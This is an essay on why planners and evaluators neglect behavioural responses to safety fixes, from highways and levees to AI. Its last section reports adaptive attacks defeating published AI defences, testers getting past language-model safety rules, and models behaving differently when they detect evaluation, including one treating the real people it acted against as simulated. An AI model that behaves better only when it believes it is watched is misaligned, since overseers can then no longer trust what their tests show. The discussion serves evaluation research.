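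Assuming that behaviour will stay fixed can make one policy look worse than it is and another look better. Someone who thinks that price and travel time hardly affect how much people drive will underestimate the benefits of a toll and overestimate those of a new lane. The underestimates help to distinguish mistakes in reasoning from self-interest, because a planner who wants a project approved has no reason to underestimate its benefits. American regulators' overestimates of the cost of cutting pollution under tradable permits also look more like mistakes in reasoning than self-interest, though a new method of cutting pollution is harder to foresee than an extra car trip.

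### Short causal chains and slow responses

John Sterman of MIT teaches system dynamics, which uses simulations to study feedback and delay. In *All models are wrong* (2002), he argues that policy resistance arises because people see the world as a series of events with outside causes. They notice the immediate result of an action but miss later effects that reach them through other people's responses. Suppose an agency widens a road and traffic fills it within ten years. If the agency attributes all the new traffic to population growth, it may widen the road again.

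Sterman also objects to the phrase "side effects", writing that "there are no side effects—only effects". Planners take credit for the effects they intended and call the ones they failed to anticipate side effects, so the phrase reflects the limits of their mental model rather than a feature of the world. Sterman's examples of policy resistance include California's failed electricity reforms, roads that create sprawl and more traffic, and germs that evolve resistance to antibiotics.

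Antibiotics still save many patients, and the usual estimates suggest that new lanes leave congestion about where it started, so Sterman goes too far in saying that our best efforts to solve problems often make them worse. Planners may also know about an effect but leave it out of their model, for instance because another specialist is responsible for it.

Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested a more basic skill, working out how a quantity builds up over time. They showed MIT graduate students a graph of water running into a bathtub at a changing rate and draining at a constant one, and asked them to draw the water level. Even with generous marking, 64% got it wrong. Many drew the level rising and falling with the inflow, although the level rises whenever more water runs in than drains out. Most of the students had backgrounds in engineering, science, economics or mathematics, and had studied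 calculus.

Some of these students might just have been bad at reading graphs, so Sterman devised an easier task. He gave 172 people at MIT's business school a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Of these, 94% correctly identified when the most people entered and when the most people left. But 58% couldn't say when the most people were inside, which was when more people began leaving than entering. Austrian university students, business students at the University of Chicago and undergraduates at Caltech did similarly poorly on such tasks.

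These tasks suggest how trained people could misjudge a behavioural response that builds up slowly, but they can't show that engineers neglect behaviour, because participants didn't have to predict any. Suppose developers build 50 houses a year behind a new levee for ten years, then 10 a year for the next ten. Building has slowed by 80%, but the number of houses at risk has grown from 500 to 600. Someone who makes the bathtub mistake might think the danger had shrunk.

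### Does training help?

In the voting experiment, economics students chose the worse game about as often as everyone else. They made up only about 15% of the sample, though, so Dal Bó and colleagues could have missed a ten-percentage-point benefit from studying economics. Performance in a number-guessing game that measures strategic reasoning didn't predict the votes either.

According to Ghidoni and colleagues' summary, *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy* (Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini, 2024) found that support for efficient reforms rose with people's cognitive ability and with their belief that other citizens could understand a reform and adjust to it. Experts who think the public is slow to understand reforms could therefore underestimate the public's response, even if they understand the incentives perfectly.

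Knowledge of a particular response seems to help more. In *Understanding Support for Cost-Ineffective Environmental Policy Instruments*, Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) conclude that misunderstanding economics is an important reason why voters support policies that cost more than they need to. Unlike environmental economists, typical respondents thought that environmental standards raise energy bills less than market-based policies such as pollution taxes do. Jiang and colleagues showed some members of the public educational videos on topics that included how firms pass their costs on to customers. The videos closed some of the gap between the public and the economists. But agreeing with economists is not the same as forecasting correctly, and a lesson about prices may not help people foresee how drivers will respond to a new lane.

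There is less evidence about professionals at work. L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh (2025), in *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*, assume that firms underestimate how much their competitors will invest, and show that an economic model with this assumption produces realistic swings in investment. This result is consistent with managers neglecting each other's responses, but it doesn't test what managers believe. The congestion-pricing study also surveyed state legislators and civil servants, and both groups recognised that compensation would increase public support. They could evidently anticipate this public reaction when asked, though it was a change in opinion rather than in driving.

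Researchers could test this more directly by asking highway engineers to forecast traffic for real projects, having some of them first list how drivers and developers might respond, and comparing the forecasts with traffic counts. Engineers might do better than students playing an unfamiliar game, because they have years of experience and colleagues who can correct them. But the students allowed for about half of the response, while some highway forecasts allowed for none. A general habit of thought also can't easily explain why New Jersey's highway planners believed in induced travel and their colleagues in design did not.

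## How do professional models, job boundaries and incentives keep the response out?

Professional models leave out the behavioural response because they treat behaviour as fixed. Job boundaries make the response another office's problem, and incentives give forecasters little to gain from looking for it. Politics can also keep it out, because admitting that people respond to a safety fix may help those who want to get rid of the fix. None of these explanations accounts for all five cases, but because they concern professions and organisations, they might explain what a general habit of thought can't, such as why a highway agency's planners believed in induced travel when its designers did not.

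### Models that take behaviour as given

If a planner gives a traffic model a fixed table of trips, the model can't predict that people will make different trips. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). At the time, governments compared policies using equations that economists had fitted to past data, such as equations for how much people spend out of each extra dollar. Lucas pointed out that these equations describe the decisions people made under the old policies. When a policy changes, people's best decisions change too, and the equations stop being true.

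Suppose that households spend 90% of a rise in income if they expect it to last and 10% if they think it is temporary. In the past, a quarter of rises were lasting, so households spent an average of 30 cents of each extra dollar. An economist who estimates this figure from the data has made no mistake, and it will keep forecasting well as long as the mix of rises stays the same. Then the government announces a permanent tax cut worth $1,000 a year to each household. An equation using the 30-cent average predicts $300 of extra spending, but households spend $900. If the government sends a one-off payment of $1,000 instead, the equation still predicts $300, but households spend $100.

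One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how taxes affect investment by assuming that firms would treat any change as permanent. But a government that wants to end a recession offers a temporary credit, so that firms will buy while it lasts. Lucas considered a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one. By his rough calculation, firms would respond about 4.5 times as strongly as the standard method implied. A model that assumes fixed behaviour can therefore understate a policy's effectiveness as well as overstate it.

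Lucas also explained how such models can stay in use. Economists' short-term forecasts were good, partly because forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, but that success was no evidence that the equations could be used to compare policies. A traffic model could stay in use for the same reason. If planners update it every few years to match new traffic counts, it will include the cars that the last road widening attracted but still predict that the next widening will attract none.

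Some economists say that engineers look for the best way to use given resources to reach a given goal, while economists expect people to find substitutes and invent things when conditions change. The usual example is a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected raw materials to run short. Simon bet that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, and in 1990 Ehrlich paid him $576.07. Deaths from heat are a better example. Alan Barreca and colleagues reported in 2016 that the effect of very hot days on American deaths fell by about 75% during the twentieth century, largely because people installed air conditioning. Projecting the earlier death rates forward would have greatly overestimated later deaths from heat.

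The economists who draw this contrast make it too neat, and they favour their own side. Metal prices swing a lot, and Simon would have lost the same bet over many other ten-year periods. Ehrlich wasn't an engineer, and the people Lucas criticised were economists. Economists can also assume too much adaptation, as some do when they estimate the cost of climate change.

Economists' training may narrow their attention in other ways. A survey asked 2,365 researchers who publish in economics and environmental science journals to list the environmental issues they thought most relevant. The economists mentioned climate change as often as the environmental scientists did but named fewer kinds of problem, according to Down To Earth's *Economists and environmental scientists see the world differently*. This fits the idea that people notice what their discipline's methods can handle, though the survey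 can't show which group forecasts better.

The best evidence that models help keep the response out comes from a survey of 92 Scandinavian experts who build traffic models or produce forecasts with them (Næss, Andersen and colleagues, 2015, *Forecasting inaccuracies*). Many of them believed in a response that their own models handled badly. About three-quarters agreed that extra road capacity increases traffic overall, yet 39% said that forecasts tend to be wrong because the models handle induced traffic poorly, and only 24% disagreed.

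One Danish model developer defended using a crude model that ignored induced traffic, arguing that some of its errors would cancel out because it was comparing four possible routes for a road. That defence is fair if the only question is which route to build. In the earlier example of a widened road, the forecast saving was 100,000 minutes a day and the true saving was 33,000. If a model overstates the savings from all four routes threefold, as in that example, the best route still ranks first. But the model also overstates the case for building any of them, because doing nothing induces no traffic for it to leave out.

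Gaps in forecasting models explain only part of the underweighting. American fuel-economy rules have included rebound for years, but the size of the figure has changed with the administration, which nothing in the model requires. The two Californian highway reviews that never mentioned induced travel are clearer evidence, because they could have discussed it in a paragraph without running any model.

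### Another office's job, and years later

The people who design a safety fix are usually responsible for how well it works, but someone else is responsible for how people use it. For example, a highway engineer has to deliver a road that carries a certain number of vehicles, while a county council decides whether developers may build houses at the far end. If the highway agency counts cars only on the new road, it won't notice the extra driving in the suburbs.

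Delay makes this worse. Suppose a city adds 10% to its highway lanes, and traffic on them grows by 3% in the first year and 10% within ten years. Evaluators who measure after one year will correctly report about 6% fewer vehicles per lane. By the tenth year the improvement will be gone, but the project team will probably have moved on to other roads.

Lucas criticised a similar habit in economic policy. Some advisers cared only about the next few quarters and hoped that people would adapt slowly. Lucas argued that governments should consider even slow adaptation when choosing a policy, but that they rarely did. Economists' models at the time implied that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation. The models roughly predicted the start of the inflation that followed, but not how the trade-off later worsened. In Lucas's theory, it worsens because people come to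 expect rising prices and plan for them.

There is little direct evidence on job boundaries. In the Scandinavian survey, about a fifth of the experts skipped the questions about what causes forecasting errors. Næss and colleagues suggest that some of those who skipped them know their own part of the process well but never have to compare their estimates with what happens. This is plausible, but it is a guess about why people didn't answer.

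A better test is whether organisations consider a response when it falls within their responsibilities. Norway's drug agency, which had to judge whether the country needed each new antibiotic, took resistance into account. Similarly, Reddit dealt with the replacement forums on its own site but had no authority over the members who moved to Voat.

Army engineers counted the new crops and buildings behind a levee as a benefit but left out the later flood damage to whatever the levee had attracted. Job boundaries can't explain the omission, because the same engineers did both in the same calculations. Timing can't explain it either, because the benefits would also have taken years to arrive.

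### Who gains from a good forecast?

American highway agencies risk little by overstating how much a new road will reduce congestion. Ionescu (2021), in *Why Don't State DOTs Believe in Induced Demand?*, summarises an article by the transport writer David Zipper, who argues that highway planners work in a system that rewards construction even when it fails to reduce congestion. Beth Osborne of the campaign group Transportation for America told him that the federal government doesn't penalise states for wrong estimates of congestion relief. State agencies also get money from fuel taxes, so extra driving helps to fund them. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the engineer Arthur Tuttle warned as early as 1927 that drivers whom congestion had kept away would fill new city roads at once.

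The strongest version of this explanation is that forecasters mislead on purpose. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, calls this strategic misrepresentation. His cost data cover 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine out of ten went over budget, by an average of 45% for railways and 20% for roads, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. Forecasts of rail passenger numbers were just as consistently too high.

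Flyvbjerg settled on deliberate exaggeration, which helps a project win funding over its competitors, partly by ruling out other explanations. He rejected honest technical mistakes because these should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as methods improve. Honest optimism would explain why estimated costs are too low and estimated benefits too high, but he found it hard to believe that a whole profession could stay naive for 70 years.

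In the 1980s Martin Wachs interviewed American planners, engineers and economists who had worked on public transport. One young planner had estimated that a tram extension would carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected official told her to produce a figure of twelve to fifteen thousand, because he thought a federal grant depended on it. When she refused, he asked her boss to give the work to someone else. Another planner raised a passenger forecast to please a local politician, who later told the press that the staff had made a big mistake.

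In 2003 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo disputed Flyvbjerg's reasoning, replying that experts don't necessarily learn from their mistakes, so a persistent error can be an honest one. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg kept discussing the question, and Kahneman interviewed planning officials in New York to learn about political pressure. They eventually agreed that honest optimism and deliberate distortion both matter. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) expects optimism to dominate in small projects that nobody powerful cares about, and distortion in large ones.

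### Could honest forecasts look like lies?

Even if every forecaster is honest, the projects that governments choose to build will tend to fall short of their forecasts. Suppose that ten proposed roads would each bring benefits of $100 million, but imprecise forecasts put five of them at $120 million and five at $80 million. These forecasts are right on average. A government that can afford only five roads will pick the ones forecast at $120 million, and each will bring $20 million less than forecast.

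Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that this happens whenever a more favourable forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead. They also ran simulations with 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan, adding random errors to the costs and benefits and picking the 100 projects that then looked best. Plausible errors produced large average overruns and shortfalls, which grew when more projects competed. They accept that planners sometimes deceive, but argue that Flyvbjerg can't infer deception from lopsided errors alone, which seems right.

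Competition for funding could also favour forecasts that leave out behavioural responses, even if nobody intends it. If two cities propose equally good road schemes but only one counts induced travel, the other city's forecast will show up to three times the benefit, as in the earlier example. That city is then more likely to get the money.

Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, also object that Flyvbjerg says the most misrepresented projects win but has no data on the ones that lost. They add that his theory is hard to refute, because an admission of lying supports it and a denial can count as another lie. They conclude from Norwegian research that politicians often approve projects against planners' advice. If so, planners in Norway have less reason to distort a forecast.

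Still, when Næss and colleagues surveyed 145 Scandinavian politicians, 82% considered traffic forecasts important in negotiations for state funding.

Other critics attack the data. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) reject the claim that delusion and deception explain cost overruns. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* quotes them as saying that the sample is unrepresentative and that it is unclear where to start measuring an overrun. They too accept that deception influences some early cost targets. Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and many co-authors (2018) reply in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, which lists inconsistent baselines and the removal of outliers among the bad practices in such research. The baseline matters a great deal because early estimates tend to be lower than those made just before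 construction. But this dispute is about building costs, from which we can learn little about whether anyone forecast a behavioural response.

Only 14% of the experts in the Scandinavian survey agreed that deliberate manipulation is a main cause of forecasting errors, and 42% disagreed. More recognised milder problems. For example, 41% agreed that forecasters are under pressure to produce what their clients or bosses want, against 32% who disagreed, and 48% said that forecasts often justify projects that politicians have already decided to build. People probably under-report misconduct in their own profession, but a forecaster can also feel pressure without giving in to it.

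### Do road forecasts show lying or a bad model?

Flyvbjerg accepts that his road traffic figures are an exception. About as many forecasts were too high as too low, which is what honest error would produce. This might seem to clear highway planners of deliberately leaving out induced travel.

A promoter of a free road has no reason to forecast a lot of traffic on it. Promoters can exaggerate the time a new road will save by predicting too little traffic on it and too much on the existing network if it isn't built. Næss and colleagues report that Morten Nicolaisen found both errors in a study of mostly Danish and British projects. New roads carried an average of 11% more traffic than planners had forecast, and planners had overestimated traffic on the existing network by 7%. But a planner who honestly used a model without induced travel would make the same two errors, so the errors alone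 don't show that incentives distorted the forecasts.

Toll roads can help to separate the effect of incentives from that of models. Promoters want high traffic forecasts because investors earn money from each vehicle, whereas a model that leaves out induced travel should still give a low forecast. In 2009 Robert Bain reported that traffic on about 100 toll roads averaged roughly 23% less than forecast. This suggests that incentives influence toll-road forecasts more than models do, though selection may contribute, because the company with the most optimistic forecast can offer the best bid.

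Both administrations that wanted weaker standards raised the rebound figure used in American car rules, which also fits their incentives. But incentives can't explain errors that hurt the people who make them, such as regulators overestimating the cost of their own pollution rules or the students voting for the worse game.

### When admitting a response looks like surrender

In 1991 the economist Albert Hirschman published *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, a study of the arguments that conservatives had used against reform since the French Revolution. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, which for a safety fix means an offset share above 1, or backfire. The futility thesis holds that the reform will change nothing, which means an offset share of about 1. Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes go wrong in these ways, but he objected to people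 who assumed it in advance. He also noticed that the two theses are hard to reconcile, because the first assumes that society reacts strongly to reform and the second that reform barely affects it.

People who have often heard these arguments may treat any mention of a behavioural response as an attack. If an engineer says that drivers will use up a tenth of the fuel savings (an offset share of 0.1), a campaigner may take this to mean that efficiency doesn't work. The engineer then has a reason to keep quiet, even if the figure wouldn't harm the policy.

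The dispute over rebound is the clearest example. According to Issues in Science and Technology, supporters of efficiency policy described rebound research as an "attack" on efficiency, and one well-known advocate called its proponents "efficiency deniers". In 2012, before a journal had published Harry Saunders's study of American industry, two consultants demanded that he retract it. The article's author is an ally of Saunders and doubts the critics' good faith, so this account isn't neutral. Some of the critics had serious objections to the data, which could be right even if they disliked the study for political reasons.

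Their fear also had some basis, since opponents did use rebound against American fuel-economy standards in 2018 and risk compensation against Britain's seat-belt law. An advocate who expects opponents to seize on a number has a practical reason not to publish it, but opponents can then supply a larger one.

If politics explains the silence, advocates would be franker among specialists than in public. Lee Schipper partly fits this, since he conceded a rebound of 10% to 40% in a specialist journal. People would also discuss a response openly when no organised opponent could use it. The history of antibiotics does not fit this second prediction. Nobody campaigned to abolish penicillin, and the people who warned about resistance were mostly doctors and scientists who wanted the drugs to keep working, yet their colleagues did little.

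### Which explanation fits which case?

| Case | Models | Job boundaries and timing | Incentives | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency | Fits early forecasts, but car rules include rebound | Fits rebound in other parts of the economy | Fits the changes in the car-rule figure | Fits well |
| Levees | Poor fit, since engineers counted new activity | Poor fit | Fits well | Little sign of it |
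| Highways | Fits well | Fits slow growth in distant suburbs | Fits well | Possible, since opponents of roads cite induced travel |
| Antibiotics | Poor fit | Fits well | Fits drug companies better than doctors | Poor fit |
| Content moderation | Fits classifiers tested on old posts | Fits users who move to other sites | Possible, but with little evidence | Little sign of it |

Highways are the best-documented case, and there the explanations combine. The standard model made it easy to leave out induced travel, and agencies that wanted to build had no reason to pay for a better one. Næss and colleagues doubt that such models remain in use for purely technical reasons. They point out that someone who wanted to manipulate a forecast would be least likely to be caught if they did it by choosing a model whose assumptions favour the project. A planner who inherits that model can then produce a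 misleading forecast in good faith. It is therefore hard to tell from studying individual planners whether misleading forecasts come from lying or honest error, because the person who runs the model may not be the one who had a motive to choose it.

For levees, incentives are the best of the four explanations, though the evidence is circumstantial. The Corps could build only if benefits exceeded costs, and counting newcomers' output but not their flood losses made that easier to show. A model that simply ignored behaviour would have left out both. Gilbert White describes the effect of the counting rule but not why anyone wrote it, and the engineers may have copied an accounting habit without thinking about whom it favoured.

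In medicine there was usually no forecast to distort. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cough is treating one patient, and any resistant infection that follows will probably be another doctor's problem. Drug companies gained from heavy use in a way most doctors did not, which helps explain the marketing but not why doctors went along with it.

Content moderation is the hardest case to judge because platforms reveal little about how they choose their tools. Tests on old posts leave out evasion for the same reason that a fixed table of trips leaves out new drivers. But the teams that run these tests may know this and correct for it in private. A high detection rate also makes a platform look good, so the platform has a motive to publish that figure rather than a less flattering one. Researchers would need to see platforms' internal forecasts to choose between these explanations.

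## Does AI safety research test its fixes against people and systems that adapt?

AI safety research often tests its fixes against attackers who adapt and has begun to test whether AI models adapt too, but it does much less to test how ordinary users adapt. Researchers who defend AI systems now expect attackers to study the defence, because many published defences failed when someone did. They also measure whether a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Few standard tests measure how ordinary users respond to a safer system, much as highway planners left out the extra trips drivers would make.

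### Defences that worked until someone studied them

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

Many teams published defences over the next few years, but at first they mostly tested them against existing attacks. Such a test shows how well a defence works against attackers who don't know about it. Using the result to predict how well it will work once they have read about it is a fixed-behaviour forecast, much like scoring a moderation classifier on old posts. A better test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs with knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences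 whose developers tested them this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to the papers, these defences would hold even if the attacker had full access to the classifier. Seven seemed strong only because they hid information that standard attacks rely on, and their classifiers were still easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits that each paper had set for an attacker.

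Under these attacks, four of the seven defended classifiers got every picture wrong, one got 5% right, and another got 9% right. If a defence appears to raise accuracy under attack from 0% to 60%, and an adaptive attack brings it back to 0%, the offset share is 1.

One defence that held up was adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier to label attacked pictures correctly. Under the new attacks, it still labelled 47% of a set of small pictures correctly, compared with about 95% for an undefended classifier that was not under attack. This was far from full protection, but the attacks did not disprove its developers' claims.

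Athalye and colleagues released their code, listed five warning signs that a defence only looks strong, and argued that anyone who proposes a defence should try to break it with an adaptive attack. Other researchers soon adopted the practice. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences from three leading conferences, and almost all of the papers reported an adaptive test. All thirteen defences still did worse than their developers had reported, and most gave no real protection. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the developers, and every team that replied accepted the result.

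By 2020, defenders had started to account for attackers' responses, but they underestimated them. Many reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without tailoring it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, and needed only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers contributed to this by showing only the final successful attack, not how it was found.

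Tramèr and colleagues chose each of the thirteen defences to illustrate a different idea, so the sample was not random and can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. But they reported on every defence they had chosen, so they did not pick out the failures afterwards.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had started to use the five warning signs of gradient obfuscation as a fixed test, treating a defence as sound if it showed none of them. Some weak defences pass that test, as Athalye and colleagues had warned they might.

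Attackers are harder to forecast than drivers. A highway planner can look up an elasticity, because drivers in different cities behave roughly alike on average. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the average result of past attacks is a poor guide to the next one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because testing each defence requires an attack designed for it.

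The same thing happened to defences for language models in 2025, when Milad Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

### Do people check less when an AI seems reliable?

Ordinary users can weaken a fix without meaning to, because checking answers takes effort and there is less reason to do it if the answers are usually right. Suppose an AI assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a user checks half of the answers and catches every mistake in that half. The user then misses mistakes in 5% of all answers. If developers halve the error rate and the user still checks half, the rate of missed mistakes falls to 2.5%. If the user checks just a fifth, it falls only to 4%. The drop in checking cancels 1.5 of the expected 2.5 percentage points of improvement, an offset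 share of 0.6.

The most direct test comes from recruitment. In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 CVs with help from AI systems of randomly assigned quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. That result would count as backfire, though it comes from one experiment on one task.

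Experiments in other fields show how far people follow bad advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps measure how much the suggestions swayed the radiologists, not their accuracy without any.

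The same year, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked alone, and a short training session on using it did not help. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and did better work. So the experiment is evidence that people trust a model too much where it is weak, not that they would be better off without it.

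Habits people form while using a tool may also persist when they work without it. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths that can turn cancerous in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients in the two periods may have differed.

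Drivers show a similar pattern with partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that volunteers who had used such a system in a Volvo for a month were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone, as at the start. By then they were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without the system. Only about ten people drove the car, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

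These systems warn drivers who seem inattentive, and drivers adapt to the warnings too. In a later trial by the Institute, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. They learned to respond before a warning escalated, but they also looked away and let go of the wheel more often around the time of the warnings. The Institute's 2024 research found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. Inattention may be cancelling out a real benefit, or the systems may not have made driving much safer to begin with.

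Warnings can also make people more careful. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool began some answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. However, warnings might lose their effect if people saw them all day.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, worry about this kind of fatigue in people who use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making payments. If an agent keeps asking for permission, its user may learn to approve everything. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. On a sparing setting, it asks permission for 20 actions, including 6 of the harmful ones, and the user reads 90% of the requests properly and catches about 5 harmful actions. On a cautious setting, it asks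 permission for 300 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, but the user reads only 40% of the requests properly and catches 4. The user would have caught 9 if they had stayed as attentive as before. Bhatia and Neuman base their worry on research into older kinds of security warning and have not measured the effect with agents.

### Can a model behave differently because someone is testing it?

Developers train a language model partly by rewarding some responses and discouraging others, and then test the result. The model learns to respond to everything in its input, including signs that a situation is artificial, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. If developers mostly reward good conduct in situations like these, the model may behave well when the signs are present and less well when they aren't. This can happen without any wish to deceive. Low-tar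 cigarettes similarly delivered much less tar to smoking machines than to smokers.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it treats as tests and 10% of the tasks it treats as real. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. It will then misbehave in 2.8% of tests and 9.1% of real tasks. Evaluators who assume it behaves the same in both will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real tasks by a factor of about three.

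When the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may not believe it or act on it. Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5, an earlier model, found that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal activity, but that this difference had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. If that is also true of newer models, the threefold error in the example is much too large. Researchers can't measure a model's awareness of being tested just by counting how often it mentions it, because Anthropic found that another model, Mythos 5, was often aware of being tested without writing so in its reasoning.

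A model does not always behave better when it thinks it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the real people it was acting against were simulated. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A model that behaves better under test is like a driver who slows down for a speed camera. In both cases, behaviour under observation is a poor guide to behaviour at other times, and anyone who assumes otherwise is forecasting as if behaviour were fixed.

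A model that recognises a test is not showing risk compensation, because it has gained no extra safety to trade for something else. Hedlund's four conditions for compensation include noticing the safety measure and having a motive. The first clearly applies to models, but it is much less clear that a model has a motive in the sense that a driver does.

A model's response is also easier to study than a driver's, and perhaps easier to change. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times on scenarios that differ in one detail, and examine its internal activity, which nobody can do with drivers. Developers can retrain a model, but rewarding it only for doing well on recognisable tests may strengthen the habit they want to remove. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a measurement of how a model responds goes out of date much faster than an estimate of how drivers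 respond.

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) likens the effects of safety instructions on AI agents to risk compensation in traffic. Fukui ran 150 simulations with groups of ten interacting agents, varying how many were instructed to behave safely. Instructing more agents reduced an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations when the agents used English, but raised it by 0.77 when they used Japanese. In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the instructions helped in eight and had no effect or did harm in the other eight.

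The benefit in English appeared consistently across three families of models, but the harm in Japanese did not, so the harm may come more from a particular model than from safety instructions. The reversal also doesn't show that agents took more risks because they were better protected, since it could just as well be a side effect, like the radon in airtight homes. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a safety measure tested in English will work in other languages.

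### What do safety evaluations measure?

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests for AI systems into three layers. The table applies these layers to false information and adds a response that each layer could detect.

| Layer | What a test would ask | Response it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the system produce false statements? | None by users |
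| Human interaction | Do people believe the false statements? | Users checking less as the system improves |
| Systemic impact | What happens to public knowledge and trust in the media? | Publishers and readers changing their habits |

If a company halves its system's rate of false statements, tests at the capability layer will show the whole improvement, but if people then check half as many answers, only tests at the human-interaction layer will show that change.

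Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected every relevant evaluation they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most measured capabilities, and few measured human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters covered only text. Coverage could be narrow even for a popular subject. Of the 83 evaluations of whether systems misrepresent or insult particular groups, 17% dealt with stereotypes about the jobs men and women do.

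This count probably makes the gap look wider than it was. Weidinger and colleagues included only evaluations of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures or sound. That excluded decades of research on how people use autopilots and other automation, and would also exclude the experiment with radiologists. The count is also three years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the same scale.

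The little evidence since then points the same way. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found that few evaluations cover multi-turn conversations. Those that do, or that involve human participants, mostly assume that the user is trying to cause harm. Evaluations that make this assumption suit research on attackers, but they can't show whether a well-meaning person has stopped checking a system's answers.

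Another kind of problem arises when the parts of a system interact, and testing each part separately can miss it. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine a chatbot that a company provides to support its employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another, from a different supplier, classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report, even though each component may have passed its own test.

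This too is a side effect and not a behavioural response, because none of these components changes in response to another's safety measures. But auditors miss it for a similar reason, since they test one part while holding the rest constant. Neumann and Singh add that each company can usually see and control only its own part, so nobody is well placed to test the whole. They argue from examples like this one and do not count how often such failures happen. Testing parts separately could also miss real behavioural responses, for example if a firm that builds on a language model dropped its own filter because it trusted the model's.

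### How much does the field already study adaptation?

AI safety research studies adaptation more than the 2023 count suggests. People who defend classifiers are now expected to test them against adaptive attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs people to look for ways round the safety rules of new language models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, these testers could still get past every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a general way round the rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Because the testers were trying to get past the rules, this figure is better evidence of progress than a score against a fixed list of attacks.

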